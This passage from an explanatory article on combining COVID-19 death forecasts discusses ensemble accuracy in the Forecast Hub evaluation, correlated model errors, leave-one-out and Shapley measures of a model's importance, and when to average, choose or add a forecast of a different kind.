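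| Karlen-pypm, the second best | 0.64 | 86% |
| IHME's later transmission model | 0.79 | 59% |
| Baseline | 1.00 | 88% |

Overall, the ensemble beat every model that contributed to it, though it beat the best one by only about 3%. Its greater advantage was that nobody had to know in advance which model would be best. The leading model changed from one phase of the pandemic to the next, and every model came first in some weeks and places and did badly in others. The ensemble seldom gave the best forecast, but it was the only model that ranked in the top half more than three-quarters of the time.

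These scores also give a rough estimate of how much error the models shared. The median score of the 26 individual models is about 0.89, and the ensemble's score was about 31% lower. If the scores are proportional to the typical size of the errors, that corresponds to a correlation of a little under one half between the models' errors, whereas independent errors would have cut the score by about 80%. The estimate is crude because the models differed in accuracy and the membership changed from week to week. Still, it suggests that the errors were far from independent, even across dozens of teams with different methods.

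The shared errors were most visible when the trend changed. Cramer and colleagues found that the models and the ensemble generally forecast too few deaths while deaths were rising and too many while they were falling. In some waves, including those in North Dakota and Florida, the ensemble's 95% intervals contained fewer than 80% of the outcomes. Errors also grew quickly as the models forecast further ahead. Forecasts four weeks ahead had about 76% more error than forecasts one week ahead. The two teams that forecast 20 weeks ahead for every state had average scores 2.9 to 4 times worse at 20 weeks than at one week.

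The evaluation did not include IHME's April curve among its 28 models, so it shows that combining many kinds of model is useful but gives little evidence about averaging three bell-shaped curves.

### What one model adds to the others

Recent work has moved from asking how accurate a model is to asking how much it improves a combination. Kim, Ray and Reich (2024), in *Beyond forecast leaderboards*, remove one model from an ensemble and measure how much worse the ensemble becomes. For a simple average scored by squared error, the importance of model i is

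φᵢ = (error of the average without i)² − (error of the average with i)²

A positive value means the model helps. The other measure repeats the calculation for every subset of the remaining models and takes a weighted average. It uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players.

Suppose three bell forecasts predict 900, 950 and 1,000 deaths, a transmission model predicts 1,700, and 1,200 people die. The transmission model has the largest error, but removing it makes the average forecast worse. The average of all four misses by about 60 deaths, while the average of the three bell forecasts misses by 250. Removing any one bell forecast instead reduces the error to fewer than 20 deaths. Each bell forecast therefore has negative importance here, even though it is more accurate than the transmission model.

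Kim and colleagues examined forecasts of deaths in Massachusetts four weeks after 27 November 2021. The Karlen-pypm model had a weighted interval score of 20.4, UMass-MechBayes 38.5 and MIT's DELPHI 123.4. Although DELPHI was by far the least accurate, it was more important to the ensemble than the other two, because it alone predicted too many deaths while nearly all the other models predicted slightly too few.

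A single case like this proves little about a model, since one that always predicts too many deaths will look valuable whenever the others are too low. Its importance has to be averaged over many forecasts. Kim and colleagues show that, for squared errors, a model's expected importance is higher when it is accurate, when its errors differ from those of the other models, and when the other models' errors resemble one another. The April 2020 bell-curve forecasts had similar errors in this way. *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025) also argues for "prioritizing independence" in infectious disease forecasting.

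### When to average, choose or add

We can use the variance formula to decide how to use three related forecasts and a possible fourth. Suppose again that the curve models' errors have a correlation of 0.8, and that a different kind of model is equally accurate but its errors have a correlation of only 0.2 with those of each curve model.

| Combination | Share of one model's error variance left |
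|---|---|
| Three curve models | 87% |
| Four curve models | 85% |
| Three curve models and the different one, equal weights | 63% |
| The same four, with half the weight on the different one | 57% |

A different kind of model is far more useful than another curve model, and its weight should not shrink as more curve models are added. The simplest way to do this is to average the curve forecasts first, then average the result with the different model's forecast. With half the weight, the different model would still help slightly if its error variance were twice that of a curve model. If its errors were more closely related to the curve models' errors, it would have to be more accurate than that to help.

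Averaging related forecasts makes sense when they predict the same quantity under the same policy and the data don't favour any of them. The gain is usually small. An equally weighted average of two forecasts is more accurate than the better one only if they miss in opposite directions and the worse one's error is less than three times the better one's. In Massachusetts, IHME's 13 April forecast and BU's both fell short of the 8,436 confirmed deaths. Their average, 5,106, was therefore better than BU's forecast but much worse than IHME's.

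Averaging the limits of the two intervals worked better. It gives a range of 1,491 to 15,357, which contains the count and has an interval score of about 13,900, much better than either model's. This is only one state, chosen because the models disagreed there, so it doesn't show that averaged intervals usually score better.

*Choosing one forecast* is better than combining them when the forecasts assume different policies. The Forecast Hub asked its teams for unconditional forecasts, but most models depended on some assumption about policy or behaviour. IHME and BU made different assumptions about school closures in Sweden, so an average of their totals would not have been a useful forecast for either policy. A forecaster should also drop a forecast with a known fault, such as outdated counts or a poor fit to recent deaths. One good score is a bad reason to choose a model, because the rankings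 changed often in Cramer and colleagues' evaluation.

Adding a different kind of model matters most when the forecast reaches more than about three weeks ahead, when restrictions are about to change, or when deaths have stopped following the curve. It is worth doing even if the related forecasts agree closely. The new model should differ in the assumption that worries the forecaster. If the worry is a second wave, a transmission model would meet this requirement, but another curve with different priors would not. If the worry is that official counts miss some deaths, a model based on hospital admissions would be a better choice than a transmission model fitted to those same counts, which would add little.
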